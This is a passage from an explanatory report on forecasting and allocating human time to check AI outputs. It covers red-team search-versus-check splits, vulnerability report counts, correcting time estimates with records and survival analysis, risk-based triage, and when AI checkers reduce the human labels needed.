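A better model may help more with checking than with searching. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that 21 organisations' reports of high and critical vulnerabilities in May were 262% above their 2025 level. But spending on searches had also risen sharply, and earlier models were already good at finding flaws. Epoch AI thought Mythos Preview's clearer advantages were fewer false positives and better severity ratings, both of which save reviewers time. The reviewers' results from May suggest they still had to check the ratings.

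### Dividing 100 hours

Suppose a red team has 100 hours and finds one possible flaw per hour of searching. The team lead expects each check to take 15 minutes, so she plans 80 hours of searching and 20 of checking. In general, if a team finds *r* flaws an hour and each takes *c* hours to check, *h* hours of searching create *hrc* hours of checking. The two add up to 100 hours when

h = 100 / (1 + rc)

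The table compares her plan with the best split for four different checking times. The two longest are the ends of Stenberg's range.

| Needed time per check | Findings checked under her plan | Left unfinished | Best split (search/check) | Findings checked with the best split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 80 | 0 | 91/9 hours | 90 |
| 15 minutes (her forecast) | 80 | 0 | 80/20 hours | 80 |
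| 1.5 hours | 13 | 67 | 40/60 hours | 40 |
| 12 hours | 1 | 79 | 8/92 hours | 7 |

If checks take 1.5 hours each, her team finds twice as many possible flaws as it would with the best split but checks only a third as many. Overestimates do less damage if the team can change its plan. If she had forecast 12 hours per check and each took 1.5, the team would have finished searching and checking in about 19 hours and could have spent the other 81 hours on a second round.

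A red team that checks each finding before looking for the next will arrive at the best split of time between finding problems and checking them, without forecasting how long either will take. This works only if the same people do both jobs. When an outside red team sends its findings to volunteers to check, its plan can look complete while leaving out all the hours the volunteers will need.

AI shifts the best split of a team's time further towards checking. If a model finds 50 possible flaws per hour of staff time, and each takes 1.5 hours to check, a team with 100 hours should spend little more than one of them searching. The formula treats every finding as equally worth checking, so a team that can pick out the serious ones may reasonably search for longer.

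### Why counts of findings don't measure safety

The number of reports depends on how many people are looking and whether anyone will accept what they find. Curl's count fell to almost zero in July because the maintainers took a month off from vulnerability reports, which didn't make the code safer.

It also depends on what the reporter calls a vulnerability. On 5 November, an Anthropic scanning service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. As Stenberg describes in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three others were not bugs. The last was wrong, and its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about. Counting the reports would overstate the number of confirmed vulnerabilities ninefold. Allowing time for only five fixes would still underestimate the work, because 41 of the reports described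 real problems, and 11 of those were still waiting when Stenberg wrote.

A low number of confirmed flaws is no more reliable. The Mythos Preview scan in May led to one confirmed vulnerability in curl. By 26 May, the curl team had 12 waiting for the next release, presumably including that one, so other searches had found about 11 more. The serious flaw that the team confirmed in September was in curl's handling of HTTP/2, a web protocol that the May scan had covered. The scan missed this flaw if the faulty code already existed in May, but Stenberg doesn't say whether it did.

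### Reviewing red-team conversations

Red teams also test AI models by talking with them, or by having another model do so, and looking for harmful replies. Testing tools can't settle whether a reply is harmful the way they can detect a memory error, so reviewers have to read and judge the conversations. The figures below are invented.

Suppose a team collects 1,000 conversations of 2,000 words each. At 200 words a minute, one person needs 167 hours to read them all. If two people grade every conversation, they spend a combined 333 hours reading.

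Suppose also that ten of the conversations are harmful, and that each grader catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. If their mistakes are independent, they will disagree about 96 conversations. A third person who spends 20 minutes on each will need another 32 hours. The total is 365 hours, 2.2 times what a planner would forecast if they counted only one reading of each conversation.

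The two graders agree on 90% of the conversations, but mostly on ones that neither flagged. At least one grader flags about 106 conversations, and both flag only 11 of those, so most flagged conversations may need a third opinion.

Reproducing a harmful reply can take many attempts, because a model may answer the same message differently each time. If the harmful reply appears in 5% of attempts, a reviewer who tries five times has a 77% chance of never seeing it, and might dismiss a real finding. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, she would need to plan for 59 attempts.

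Unread conversations can also make a model look safer than the evidence justifies. If reviewers read all 1,000 conversations and found nothing harmful, they could be 95% confident that harmful replies occur in less than about 0.3% of such conversations. If they ran out of time after reading a random 100 and found nothing harmful, the limit would be about 3%, but the team could still truthfully report that it had run 1,000 conversations and confirmed no harm. Both limits assume that the reviewers recognise every harmful reply, and they apply only to the kinds of conversation the team tried.

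## Correcting time estimates with records and timed tests

A red team that forecasts 167 hours of reading and then spends 365 can use the mistake to improve its next forecast if it recorded both numbers. The same applies to an engineer who checks code or an analyst who checks memos. They don't need to know why they misjudged a check, as long as they are likely to misjudge the next one in a similar way.

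### Building the record

The team first has to define when a check is finished, or the record will mix thorough checks with quick glances. At the billing company, a reviewer might count a payment change as checked only after she has traced every way it can charge a customer and confirmed that the tests fail if she breaks the code on purpose. Gruschke and Jørgensen, in *Assessing Uncertainty of Software Development Effort Estimates*, dealt with the same problem in programming tasks by testing each program themselves and sending it back until it passed, so the developers couldn't meet a forecast by stopping early.

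Before starting, the reviewer writes down the most likely time the check will take and a range, such as "30 minutes, and 80% sure of 20 to 60". She then times the check, pausing the clock when someone interrupts her, and notes whether she accepted the output, rejected it or gave up.

The team then groups similar checks. In *An Effort Prediction Interval Approach Based on the Empirical Distribution*, Jørgensen and Sjøberg recommend grouping jobs whose estimates are about equally uncertain, even if the jobs are of different types. For example, a payment change and a login change might belong together if both depend on outside services that can fail to reply. For *Practical application of reference class forecasting for cost and time estimations*, Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam (2021) interviewed 76 project managers about what makes projects similar. Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues report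 in *Reference class forecasting* that Servranckx and colleagues found that matching projects on more properties made forecasts more accurate but left fewer past projects to learn from.

### Choosing a correction

Suppose the engineer has completed ten similar checks, with overrun ratios of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3, 1.5, 1.8, 2.2, 3.0 and 6.0. She expects the next check to take 30 minutes.

| Correction | Ratio | Corrected forecast |
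|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 30 minutes |
| Median | 1.4 | 42 minutes |
| Mean | 1.96 | 59 minutes |
| Eighth of the ten values | 2.2 | 66 minutes |

A batch budget should use the mean time per check, because the expected total is the sum of the averages. If a reviewer has 20 checks with a median time of 42 minutes and a mean of 58.8 minutes, a budget based on the median is 14 hours and one based on the mean is 19.6 hours. The median is a good guess for any one check, but it doesn't account for how long the longest checks run, and the team still has to spend those hours.

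An engineer who promises to finish one check by a deadline should base the promise on a high percentile, a time that most similar checks would not exceed. Suppose each minute of lateness is four times as bad as a minute set aside and not used. The engineer should then allow enough time for an 80% chance of finishing. At that point, another minute has a 20% chance of preventing a minute of lateness and an 80% chance of going unused, so the expected benefit of adding it equals the expected waste. Jørgensen argues more generally in *Evaluating probabilistic software development effort estimates* that the way people score an estimate should match the consequences of its errors for them.

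If the next check resembles the last ten, its time is equally likely to fall into any of the 11 gaps below, between and above theirs. It therefore has an 8 in 11 chance (73%) of taking no more than 66 minutes, the eighth-shortest time. For at least an 80% chance, she should use the ninth and allow 90 minutes. By the same reasoning, the range from the shortest time to the longest, 24 minutes to three hours, has an 82% chance of containing the next check. A 90% range would need at least 19 records.

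The mean also depends heavily on one check, which had a ratio of 6.0. Without it, the mean would fall from 1.96 to 1.51, and the corrected forecast from 59 minutes to 45. The engineer should keep that check and collect more records, because if one check in ten really does take six times as long as forecast, a budget that ignores it will be too small. She may want to discard it, as Gruschke and Jørgensen's student developers frequently did when they treated very large overruns as irrelevant to later tasks.

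If forecasts differ in length, reviewers planning time for a batch should compare total actual minutes with total forecast minutes instead of averaging the ratios. Suppose a check forecast to take ten minutes takes an hour, and another forecast to take two hours takes 96 minutes. The ratios of actual to forecast time average 3.4, but the two checks together take only 1.2 times their combined forecast.

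### Checks that nobody finished

If reviewers record only the checks they complete, the longest checks are the most likely to be missing. Suppose the engineer forecast 30 minutes for each of her ten checks but abandoned two. She gave up after 36 minutes on one that would have taken 90, and after 75 minutes on another that would have taken 180.

Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when patients leave a study early, can correct for much of this. It treats an abandoned check as one that would have taken longer than the time already spent. Each check starts with 10% of the weight. She abandoned one at 36 minutes, so the method divides its 10% equally among the five that lasted longer, raising each to 12%. The other abandoned check lasted the longest, so its 12% remains as "more than 75 minutes".

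| | Completed checks only | Survival analysis | If she had finished all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 36 minutes | 39 minutes | 42 minutes |
| Enough for 80% of checks | 54 minutes | 66 minutes | 66 minutes |
| Mean | 40 minutes | at least 45 minutes | 59 minutes |

Survival analysis gives only a minimum for the mean, because nobody knows how much longer than 75 minutes the last check would have taken. It also assumes that she gave up for reasons, such as a meeting, that were unrelated to how much work remained. If she gave up because she could see hours of work ahead, even the corrected figures will be too low.

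Jørgensen and Moløkken's *Eliminating Over-Confidence in Software Development Effort Estimates* retells Kahneman and Tversky's account of a team writing a school textbook. The team's members expected to need between 18 months and three years. One of them, an expert on curricula, then recalled that most comparable teams had never finished, and that the rest had taken five to nine years, with a median of seven. That median covers only the teams that finished, and since most did not, the median outcome for all the teams was never finishing the textbook.

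Missing tasks also affect the evidence on AI. METR's second trial of AI coding tools lost many tasks that developers didn't want to do without AI. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated that AI made the recorded tasks 6% faster. The estimate rose to 20% when TFD assumed that half the tasks and developers were missing and that AI would have helped those more than usual. TFD offers this only as a rough illustration, since nobody can properly correct for tasks that left no record.

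### Time spent and time needed

Even a complete record doesn't show whether reviewers stopped at the right time. Jørgensen and Sjøberg warn that a poor estimate can become accurate because people treat it as a target, especially when the specification is vague. Shape of Code's *Over/under estimation factor for most estimates* (2022) analysed 8,252 short software tasks and found that 30% took longer than estimated, 33% took less time and 37% took exactly the estimated time. Some exact matches probably come from rounding, but others may be tasks that people stretched or cut to fit the estimate.

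Planted errors can show how long checks need to be. Suppose a colleague plants one fault in each of 20 changes, and reviewers search each change for up to 30 minutes. They find 12 of the faults after an average of 12 minutes and miss the other eight. It would be a mistake to conclude that a fault takes 12 minutes to find, because that leaves out the four hours they spent on the eight they missed. If the chance of noticing a fault is the same in every minute, the best estimate is the total search time divided by the number found:

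(12 × 12 + 8 × 30) / 12 = 32 minutes

If one real change in five is faulty, a reviewer who finds nothing wrong with a change would then need to spend about 50 minutes on it to be 95% sure it is correct. An estimate based only on the successful searches would be 19 minutes.

If the planted faults are all misspelt variable names, a team will learn little about how long reviewers take to notice a double charge after a lost reply. Reviewers who suspect a test may also search harder than usual, and someone has to remove every planted fault before the code is used. Teams can avoid some of these problems by using old outputs whose real errors were discovered later, as Brodeur and colleagues did when they timed researchers looking for coding errors in published studies.

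Comparing two independent reviews gives an estimate of how many faults reviewers miss, without planting any. Suppose two reviewers each spend 30 minutes on every output in a batch. The first finds 12 faults and the second finds ten, with six on both lists. The first reviewer caught six of the second's ten, so she seems to find about 60% of faults. Her 12 would then be 60% of 20, so the pair, who found 16 between them, missed about four. Finding 60% in half an hour also implies that she takes an average of 33 minutes to find any given fault. But if some faults are hard for both reviewers to see, they will have missed more than four, and the true average will be longer.

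### Evidence from past errors

No published study seems to have tested any of these corrections on forecasts of how long AI outputs take to check. Studies that use planted or known errors come closest. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, for example, gave people a mix of right and wrong AI outputs and timed them, but used the results to compare displays, not to correct forecasts. The evidence for the other methods comes from software development, construction and everyday tasks.

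Jørgensen and Sjøberg came closest to testing the whole procedure. They grouped records of 145 software projects by size and estimation method, then set a range for each project using the errors on others in its group. The ranges meant to contain 60% of outcomes contained 58%, and those meant to contain 90% contained 85%. In three of the four groups, people had tended to overestimate, so the correction would have lowered the typical forecast.

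In a second test, 13 software professionals gave 90% ranges for the effort a series of tasks would take, and learned the true effort after each one. On the last five tasks, their ranges contained 68% of outcomes. Ranges calculated from each person's own earlier errors contained 82%, but were more than twice as wide. When Jørgensen and Sjøberg narrowed the calculated ranges until they also contained 68%, the professionals' own ranges were somewhat narrower, at 1.3 times the estimate compared with 1.7. This suggests that the professionals had some idea which tasks were more uncertain, even though they were too confident overall. A team might therefore benefit from keeping its reviewers' ranges and widening them all by the same factor, although the study didn't test this.

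Reference class forecasting applies the same idea to large projects. Planners collect comparable finished projects, see how far each exceeded its budget, and raise the new budget until it has a chosen chance of covering the cost. Britain made this compulsory for major public projects in 2003. *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) compared 39 transport projects approved after that date with an earlier government study of 50 large public projects. The average cost overrun was 38% in the earlier projects and 5% in the later ones.

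The two sets of projects may have differed in other ways, so Park also looked at 68 American transport projects whose planners hadn't used the method. Their budgets were supposed to be enough for 70% of projects but were enough for only 53%. The British budgets were supposed to be enough for 50% and were enough for 62%, a difference small enough to be chance. The correction made budgets about right on average but didn't show which projects would go wrong. Individual British projects still ranged from 58% under budget to 176% over.

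These results measure money, not time, and they cover only completed projects. Park notes that many of the worst projects were never finished. Larger budgets also give people more to spend, and a reviewer given 59 minutes instead of 30 could similarly use all the time without checking any better. Planners who know that someone will adjust their forecasts may start making more optimistic ones. Reviewers could instead add their own margin, and the team would then correct the same error twice. The team could detect either change by comparing new ratios with old ones.

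*Practical application and empirical evaluation of reference class forecasting for project management* is one of the few studies to test reference class forecasting on time. It found that the method forecast both cost and duration better than two standard techniques, though according to Cantarelli and colleagues it used data from a single construction project. Their own review of 61 articles found mostly favourable results. An Icelandic study they reviewed found no clear reason to adopt the method for roads, perhaps because the existing forecasts were already fairly accurate.

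### Showing people their errors

A team could show reviewers their past overruns and let them adjust. Jørgensen and Moløkken tested this with 19 teams at a Norwegian software company. Each team estimated the same project and gave a minimum and maximum they were "almost sure" of. Nine of the teams first had to recall how far similar projects had missed their estimates. On average, they recalled that about a third of those projects had overrun by more than 50%.

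Recalling this raised the average minimum from 71% of the estimate to 88%, but left the average maximum almost unchanged (146%, compared with 150% for the other teams). Six of the nine teams gave a maximum well below what their own recollections implied. These teams accepted that a project was unlikely to finish early but not that it might finish very late. Jørgensen and Moløkken recommend more detailed instructions and a trained facilitator who asks teams to justify any departure from the record. A spreadsheet that multiplies the forecast automatically would also prevent teams from using the past selectively.

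Feedback after every task works better, but slowly. Jørgensen and Moløkken describe an earlier experiment in which 12 professionals gave 90% ranges for the effort of 30 maintenance tasks and learned the true effort after each one. Their ranges contained the true effort for 64% of the first ten tasks, 70% of the next ten and 81% of the last ten. Direct training in setting ranges had a similarly limited effect on the student programmers in Connolly and Dean's study.

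Gruschke and Jørgensen found less improvement over fewer tasks. Ten professionals each completed five programming tasks. For the first three, they were on average 94% sure that the work would take between half and twice their estimate, but only 60% of the tasks fell in that range. For the last two, they were 91% sure and 80% fell in that range. Their confidence had barely changed, so the gap narrowed mainly because their estimates became more accurate as they got to know the software.

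Five students did the same with at least 14 smaller tasks each, and three showed signs of learning. Those three mostly used an explicit rule, such as basing their confidence on how often their earlier ranges had been right, while the other two relied mainly on intuition. With so few people, this is weak evidence that rules help, but it fits Yu and colleagues' finding that using AI did not by itself correct people's belief that it was faster.

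### Listing the steps first

A reviewer without records can list the steps of a check before estimating the total time. Moher's *Tempering optimistic bias in temporal predictions* cites experiments by Kruger and Evans in which people who broke a task into steps gave longer estimates and underestimated less. A Colby College blog describes a 2008 study by Forsyth and Burt in which adding up separate estimates for each part had a similar effect. But Huang (2021) found that breaking down a to-do list did not reduce online workers' underestimates.

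Carney (2023) found that listing steps lengthened estimates only when the uncertainty came from chance, and had not yet tested whether the estimates became more accurate. The restriction to chance could limit the method's use in reviewing, where much of the uncertainty comes from what the reviewer doesn't yet know, such as whether the payment change charges customers twice.

Listing steps can also make an overestimate worse. For the two-line payment change, a list might have helped the engineer remember to allow time for tracing the code's effects, which took 45 minutes. But if she had allowed five minutes for each of the six steps of checking the 1,400-line renaming, she would have forecast 30 minutes for a 15-minute job. She could learn which way her estimates tend to be wrong only from a record of similar checks.

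### How long a record stays useful

Records of past checks become misleading when the work changes. The UK government's *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals* revisited correction factors from 2004 more than a decade after they came into use. Teams that check AI output can't wait that long. METR's two trials began months apart, but AI added 19% to task times in the first and cut them by an estimated 18% for returning developers in the second. If both figures are right, a team that still relied on the first would forecast 119 minutes for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI and now takes 82 with it. These figures cover whole tasks, so checking times may have changed faster or slower.

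New checking tools can also make old time records inaccurate. In Irons and colleagues' experiment, checking against retrieved passages took 28% less time than checking against full articles. A team that got the same saving but still relied on its old records would overestimate checking time by 39%.

Using only recent checks keeps a record up to date but makes it less reliable, because there are fewer of them. Suppose the typical overrun ratio drifts by a fraction *d* each week and the team completes *k* checks a week. Records from the last *w* weeks are on average *w*/2 weeks old, so they are wrong by about *dw*/2. The random error is about *s*/√(*kw*), where *s* is the standard deviation of the logarithms of the ratios (about 0.6 for the ten ratios above). The sum of the squares of these two errors is smallest when

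w = (2s² / (kd²))^(1/3)

If the team does five checks a week and the drift is 1% a week, it should use about the last 11 weeks of records. If the drift is 4% a week, the team should use only the last four or five weeks, which leaves about 22 checks.

A new model or tool can also change checking times suddenly. The team can test for this by comparing the next ten overrun ratios with the old median. If nothing had changed, nine or more of the ten would fall on the same side of the median only about 2% of the time. If nine or more do, the team should start a new group of records and allow wider ranges than the old records suggest until the new group is large enough.

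## Choosing which outputs get a long check

A team that forecasts its checking time accurately may still not have enough of it. If 100 outputs need 60 hours of checking and the team has 40, someone has to choose which outputs to check fully. The team can base this triage on how long each check will probably take, how likely each output is to be wrong, or how much harm a missed error would do.

These can point in different directions. The table compares four outputs at the billing company, using invented figures.

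| Output | Needed time | Chance of a serious fault | Extra work if nobody catches it | Work saved per hour of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-line change to payment retries | 100 minutes | 30% | 100 hours | 18 hours |
| 1,400-line renaming | 15 minutes | 2% | 10 hours | 0.8 hours |
| New chart for an internal page | 60 minutes | 40% | 1 hour | 0.4 hours |
| Reworded help page | 5 minutes | 10% | 30 minutes | 0.6 hours |

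The last column is the chance of a fault times the work it would cause, divided by the checking time. It assumes that a full check always finds the fault. Only the check of the payment change is expected to save more time than it takes. The team would leave that check until last if it did the quickest checks first, and would start with the renaming if it gave long checks to the largest changes. The chart is the most likely to be wrong, but a wrong chart does little damage.

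The same calculation applies to the batch of 100. Suppose, as before, that 16 of the 80 easy outputs and ten of the 20 hard ones are faulty. An hour of checking finds an average of 0.8 faults among the easy outputs and 0.25 among the hard ones. The team should therefore start with the hard outputs only if a missed fault in one does more than 3.2 times as much harm as a missed fault in an easy one.

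### Predicting effort

To predict which changes would take the most effort, Dao and colleagues studied 33,707 changes that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. They classed a change as high-effort if its count of reviews and comments was in the top fifth. Their model used only what is known when the agent submits the change, such as its size, the types of file it touches and whether the description includes a plan. A team that looked at only the 20% of changes the model ranked highest would catch 69% of the high-effort ones.

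Dao and colleagues also report the model's AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen change that takes a lot of review effort above a randomly chosen one that takes less. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1. When they trained the model on older changes and tested it on newer ones, its AUC was 0.96, compared with 0.93 for size alone. On projects the model hadn't seen, its AUC fell to 0.83 and that of size alone to 0.65. A team that adopts a model trained on other people's projects should expect results closer to the lower figures.

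Even when the AUC is high, most flagged changes may not be high-effort. Among changes of under 51 lines, the AUC was 0.96, but high-effort changes were so rare that they made up only 3.5% of the fifth with the highest predictions.

The number of reviews and comments also depends on how much checking people chose to do. About 28% of the changes were merged within a minute, presumably before anyone had read them properly. The model learns to classify similar changes as easy to check, although nobody knows how long a proper check would have taken.

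Dao and colleagues found that some of the changes that took a lot of effort to review, but which the model had missed, were small and looked safe, then stalled when the agent couldn't deal with a reviewer's feedback. They recommend flagging changes that add more than 500 lines and quickly rejecting complex ones that come without a plan. Because a size limit could penalise large changes that a project needs, they suggest exceptions for changes linked to a known issue. At the billing company, the 500-line rule would flag the harmless renaming but not the double charge.

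Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026) had much less success with the same dataset in *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests*. They included human-written changes and tried to predict the number of comments and the hours until merging. The information available at submission explained 20% of the variation in comments and 12% of the variation in merging time, and their forecasts of merging time were off by an average of 24 hours. Explaining 12% of the variation makes the typical error only about 6% smaller than guessing the average every time.

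Their models were 92% accurate at predicting whether a change would merge at all, but guessing "yes" every time would have been just as accurate, because about 92% of the changes merged.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they predicted different things. It is easier to tell whether a change is among the fifth that take the most effort to review than to predict exactly how many comments it will get. Merging time also depends on the length of the queue, the speed of the automated tests and who is available to review, none of which is visible in the change. Pansuriya and colleagues add that a small change can start a long discussion about design, while a large one can merge quickly if it follows a familiar pattern.

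Neither study measured how many minutes reviewers worked. The first billing change would look low-effort by Dao and colleagues' measure and slow by merging time, but neither measure would show that it needed 70 minutes of checking.

Researchers used calendar time as a proxy for effort before AI agents became common. Chouchen and colleagues, for example, counted the hours from submission to completion and planned to exclude reviews completed within 24 hours because they might be urgent. That would have removed many quick checks, whose effort reviewers are most likely to overestimate.

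### Predicting errors and harm

Meta uses a model that estimates how likely a change is to cause a failure in a live service. Adams and colleagues give an example in which flagging 10% of changes catches 60% of those that cause such failures. A flagged change would then be 13.5 times as likely to cause a failure as an unflagged one, so an hour of review would usually do more good if spent on flagged changes. But 40% of the harmful changes would still go unflagged.

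Meta's thresholds also depend on where a change comes from. By default, only the 5% of human-written changes with the lowest risk scores qualify for its automated review. The limit is 50% for AI and bot changes that follow approved procedures, and 20% for changes from other automated sources.

The size of a code change may predict its risk less well than it predicts the effort needed to check it. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026), a case study at Amazon's Prime Video, found that the number of lines added or deleted was a noisy predictor of risky changes, and that the structural complexity of the code was a much stronger one. The best model detected 83% of the risky changes on average.

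For security flaws, *Cyber-JEV* (2026) proposes scoring every function that a change touches, before and after the change. A higher score afterwards suggests that the change added risk. The ranking also uses the new version's score, so a function that was already dangerous stays in the ranking even if the change barely affected it. The team then gives deeper checks to as many of the top functions as it has time for.

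A risk score may not reflect how bad a failure would be. According to *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026), AI ratings may be able to replace human ones when the stakes are low and it is clear what the rater should look for, but experts should still rate outputs on subjects such as safety and mental health. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends considering the consequences of an error, whether anyone could reverse them, how unusual the case is and how good the evidence is. Jarmak would show these factors separately, because reviewers can't easily challenge a single unexplained score.

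### Checking in stages

A team can wait until someone has looked at an output before deciding how long to spend on it. It can run automatic tests, give whatever passes a short human check, and then make a new forecast before either committing to a long check or deliberately rejecting the output.

The tests take little of the reviewer's time and remove outputs that plainly don't work. Passing them shows only that the output meets the conditions somebody wrote down. Similarly, a Lean file can prove a different theorem from the one in the paper. So the short human check should concentrate on what the tests leave out. For the payment change, the engineer might ask what happens if the provider's reply gets lost. She probably couldn't answer in 15 minutes, but she would know she needed to trace the reference number.

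The second forecast can be much better than the first. In the 100-output batch, every easy check is over within 15 minutes, so a reviewer who is still working then has a hard one with 105 minutes left. If she went by the batch's average of 36 minutes, she might expect to need only another 21. Real outputs don't divide so neatly, but if most checks are short and a few are very long, a check that has passed the usual time will often need more extra time than the original forecast allowed.

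Rejecting an output is reasonable if the long check would take more effort than the output is worth. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries about code changes written by AI. Most did not treat AI authorship as a reason to reject a change. They wanted a limited scope, a rationale that fitted the project, evidence beyond the automatic tests, a contributor who would answer questions and someone to maintain the code. If these were missing, they said they were more likely to postpone the review, pass it to someone else or reject the change, though the survey did not observe what they actually did. A reviewer can look for most of these five things in a few minutes.

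Sending an output back can also make it quicker to check. If the agent had submitted the 1,400-line renaming without its script, the engineer could have asked for the script instead of reading every line. But some rejected outputs will be correct. If half of the hard outputs in the batch are correct and the team rejects 12 hard outputs for lack of time, it throws away about six correct ones. The team should record all 12 as unchecked instead of faulty, or its error records will be wrong.

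### Applying this to the 100 outputs

The third and fourth rows of the table add two ways of working to the earlier comparison. The team still has 40 hours, and reviewers can resume an unfinished check without losing time.

| How the team works | Complete checks |
|---|---|
| Stop every check after 24 minutes | 80 |
| Do the same, then use the 12 spare hours on unfinished checks | 87 |
| Stop after 15 minutes, then return to unfinished checks | 88 |
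| Flag 20 outputs with a predictor and stop the others after 15 minutes | up to 89 |
| Know every needed time in advance | 90 |

The predictor in the fourth row is about as good as Dao and colleagues' model, so 14 of the 20 outputs it flags are hard. The other 80 outputs take 20 hours, and the team completes 74 of them. That leaves 20 hours for the flagged outputs, which is enough to complete the six easy ones and nine of the hard ones, bringing the total to 89 complete checks.

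But the reviewers don't know which six flagged outputs are easy. If they check the flagged outputs in random order and finish each before starting the next, they will complete about 87 checks in total on average. If they instead spend 15 minutes on each flagged output before returning to the unfinished ones, they will complete 88, the same number they could complete without the predictor.

The predictor is more useful if the hard outputs matter most. The team could fully check all 20 flagged outputs, 14 of them hard, in 29.5 hours. Without a predictor, it would spend 25 hours on the 15-minute checks and have time to finish checking only eight hard outputs. With the predictor, though, it would have only 10.5 hours for the other 80 outputs, enough for 42 short checks.

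The 15-minute limit also depends on a good forecast. If the team set it at 14 minutes, the first pass would complete nothing.

### Cheap and expensive checkers

Automated checkers can work in stages too. Xue, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling via Budgeted Multi-Attribute Verification*, studied outputs that must meet several criteria, each with its own checker. Some checkers take more resources to run than others, and their scores are noisy, so each may have to run many times. Because failing any one criterion disqualifies an output, accepting it requires good evidence that it meets them all.

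The number of runs needed to certify an output depends on how far it clears the threshold. An output that clears it by 0.1 needs about four times as many runs as one that clears it by 0.2. The researchers' algorithm keeps estimating which outputs it can certify with the fewest runs and concentrates on those. When the budget runs out, it leaves the rest undecided.

In simulations with 12 outputs and four checkers, the most expensive checker cost up to 40 times as much as the cheapest. The algorithm certified more good outputs than either a method that spread its budget evenly or one that adapted to the results but ignored cost. Considering cost helped most when only the most expensive checker could expose the bad outputs. When the cheapest checker could expose them, the two adaptive methods spent about the same amount on expensive checks of bad outputs.

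Xue and colleagues also tested the algorithm on an AI model's answers to 100 school maths questions, using three checkers. The lightest only confirmed that an answer contained a readable result. The medium one solved the problem once and compared answers, and the heaviest solved it five times and used the majority answer. The same model wrote the original answers and solved the problems for the checkers, so it could make the same mistake each time, and a certified answer could still be wrong. The test measured effort in computing, not human time. A team that used this approach would find its hardest outputs left undecided, because the algorithm favours whatever takes the least effort to certify.

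### When an AI checker costs less than people

To triage outputs by chance of error, a team needs to estimate how often each type of output is wrong. It can have people check a random sample, or have an AI check many outputs and use a smaller number of human judgements to correct for the AI's mistakes. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) worked out when the second method is cheaper.

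Let θ be the share of outputs that are correct. If people check *B* random outputs, the expected squared error of their estimate is θ(1 − θ)/B. To bring this down to a target of τ², they need θ(1 − θ)/τ² labels. (Here τ measures precision, not the time it takes to find a fault.)

Now suppose an AI checker accepts a share *s* of correct outputs and a share *a* of incorrect ones. The share it accepts overall is

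q = sθ + a(1 − θ)

so the team can recover the share that is correct:

θ = (q − a) / (s − a)

The team needs human labels to estimate *s* and *a*, and AI judgements to estimate *q*. Any error in these estimates grows when the team divides by s − a, so a checker that accepts correct and incorrect outputs at similar rates is of little use. If the team uses *B* human labels, divided in the best way between correct and incorrect outputs, and *M* AI judgements, the expected squared error is about A/B + D/M, where

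A = [θ√(s(1 − s)) + (1 − θ)√(a(1 − a))]² / (s − a)²

D = q(1 − q) / (s − a)²

More AI judgements reduce only the second term. If a human label costs *h* and an AI judgement costs *m*, the cheapest combination is the one where an extra dollar spent on either reduces the error equally:

A / (hB²) = D / (mM²)

Solving this for the target error gives a total cost of (√(hA) + √(mD))²/τ². Human labels alone cost hθ(1 − θ)/τ². The AI method is therefore cheaper when

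(√A + √(Dm/h))² < θ(1 − θ)

The target τ² cancels out, so the required precision doesn't affect which method takes less effort. If AI judgements take no effort, the condition simplifies to A < θ(1 − θ).

The example below assumes that 80% of outputs are correct, that the team wants a standard error of three percentage points and that AI judgements are free.

| | People only | Weaker AI checker | Stronger AI checker |
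|---|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs accepted | | 95% | 95% |
| Incorrect outputs accepted | | 40% | 10% |
| Right judgements overall | | 88% | 94% |
| Human labels needed | 178 | 273 | 85 |

The weaker checker is right 88% of the time, but using it takes over 50% more human labels than doing without it. Most of its accuracy comes from accepting outputs that were very likely to be correct anyway.

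Suppose each human label costs $15 and each AI judgement costs five cents. With the stronger checker, the cheapest combination is about 93 human labels and 2,850 AI judgements, which costs about $1,540. Using only human labels would cost about $2,670. Human labels alone would be cheaper if they cost less than about 77 cents each.

The saving may be smaller in practice. About 24 of the 93 labels have to be for incorrect outputs, and people would need to check around 120 outputs to find that many incorrect ones. Choi and colleagues acknowledge the extra checking but leave it out of the comparison.

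They tested the condition by having eight AI models judge one another's answers to multiple-choice questions, which gave 56 pairings. Even with free AI judgements, only six pairings needed fewer human labels than direct checking. On a second set of questions that included images, none did. The best pairing, GPT-5.5 judging the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, cut the labels needed by about 31%. Claude Sonnet 5 was right 84% of the time when it judged GPT-5.5's answers, but using it would have required four times as many human labels as direct checking. Newer models may be better checkers, but the outputs they have to check will probably contain subtler mistakes.

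An earlier paper, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), also found that an AI judge beats human-only evaluation under some conditions but not others, and that human labels are essential to correct the judge's bias.

### Why low-priority outputs still need some full checks

If a team fully checks only the outputs it has flagged, it can't learn what it is missing in the rest. Suppose it checks the 20 flagged outputs in a batch of 100, finds ten faulty and accepts the other 80 unread. The batch could contain anywhere from ten to 90 faulty outputs.

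AI confidence scores don't solve this problem. All eight models that Choi and colleagues tested on the questions with images were overconfident on average. A team that mainly checks answers the AI was unsure about will see too few of the AI's confident mistakes. The scores can still help sort outputs into groups, as long as the team takes a random sample from each group and weights the results by group size. With 200 labels for GPT-5.5's answers to the text questions, the estimate's typical error was 2.5 percentage points when larger groups got larger samples, and 4.6 when all groups got samples of the same size.

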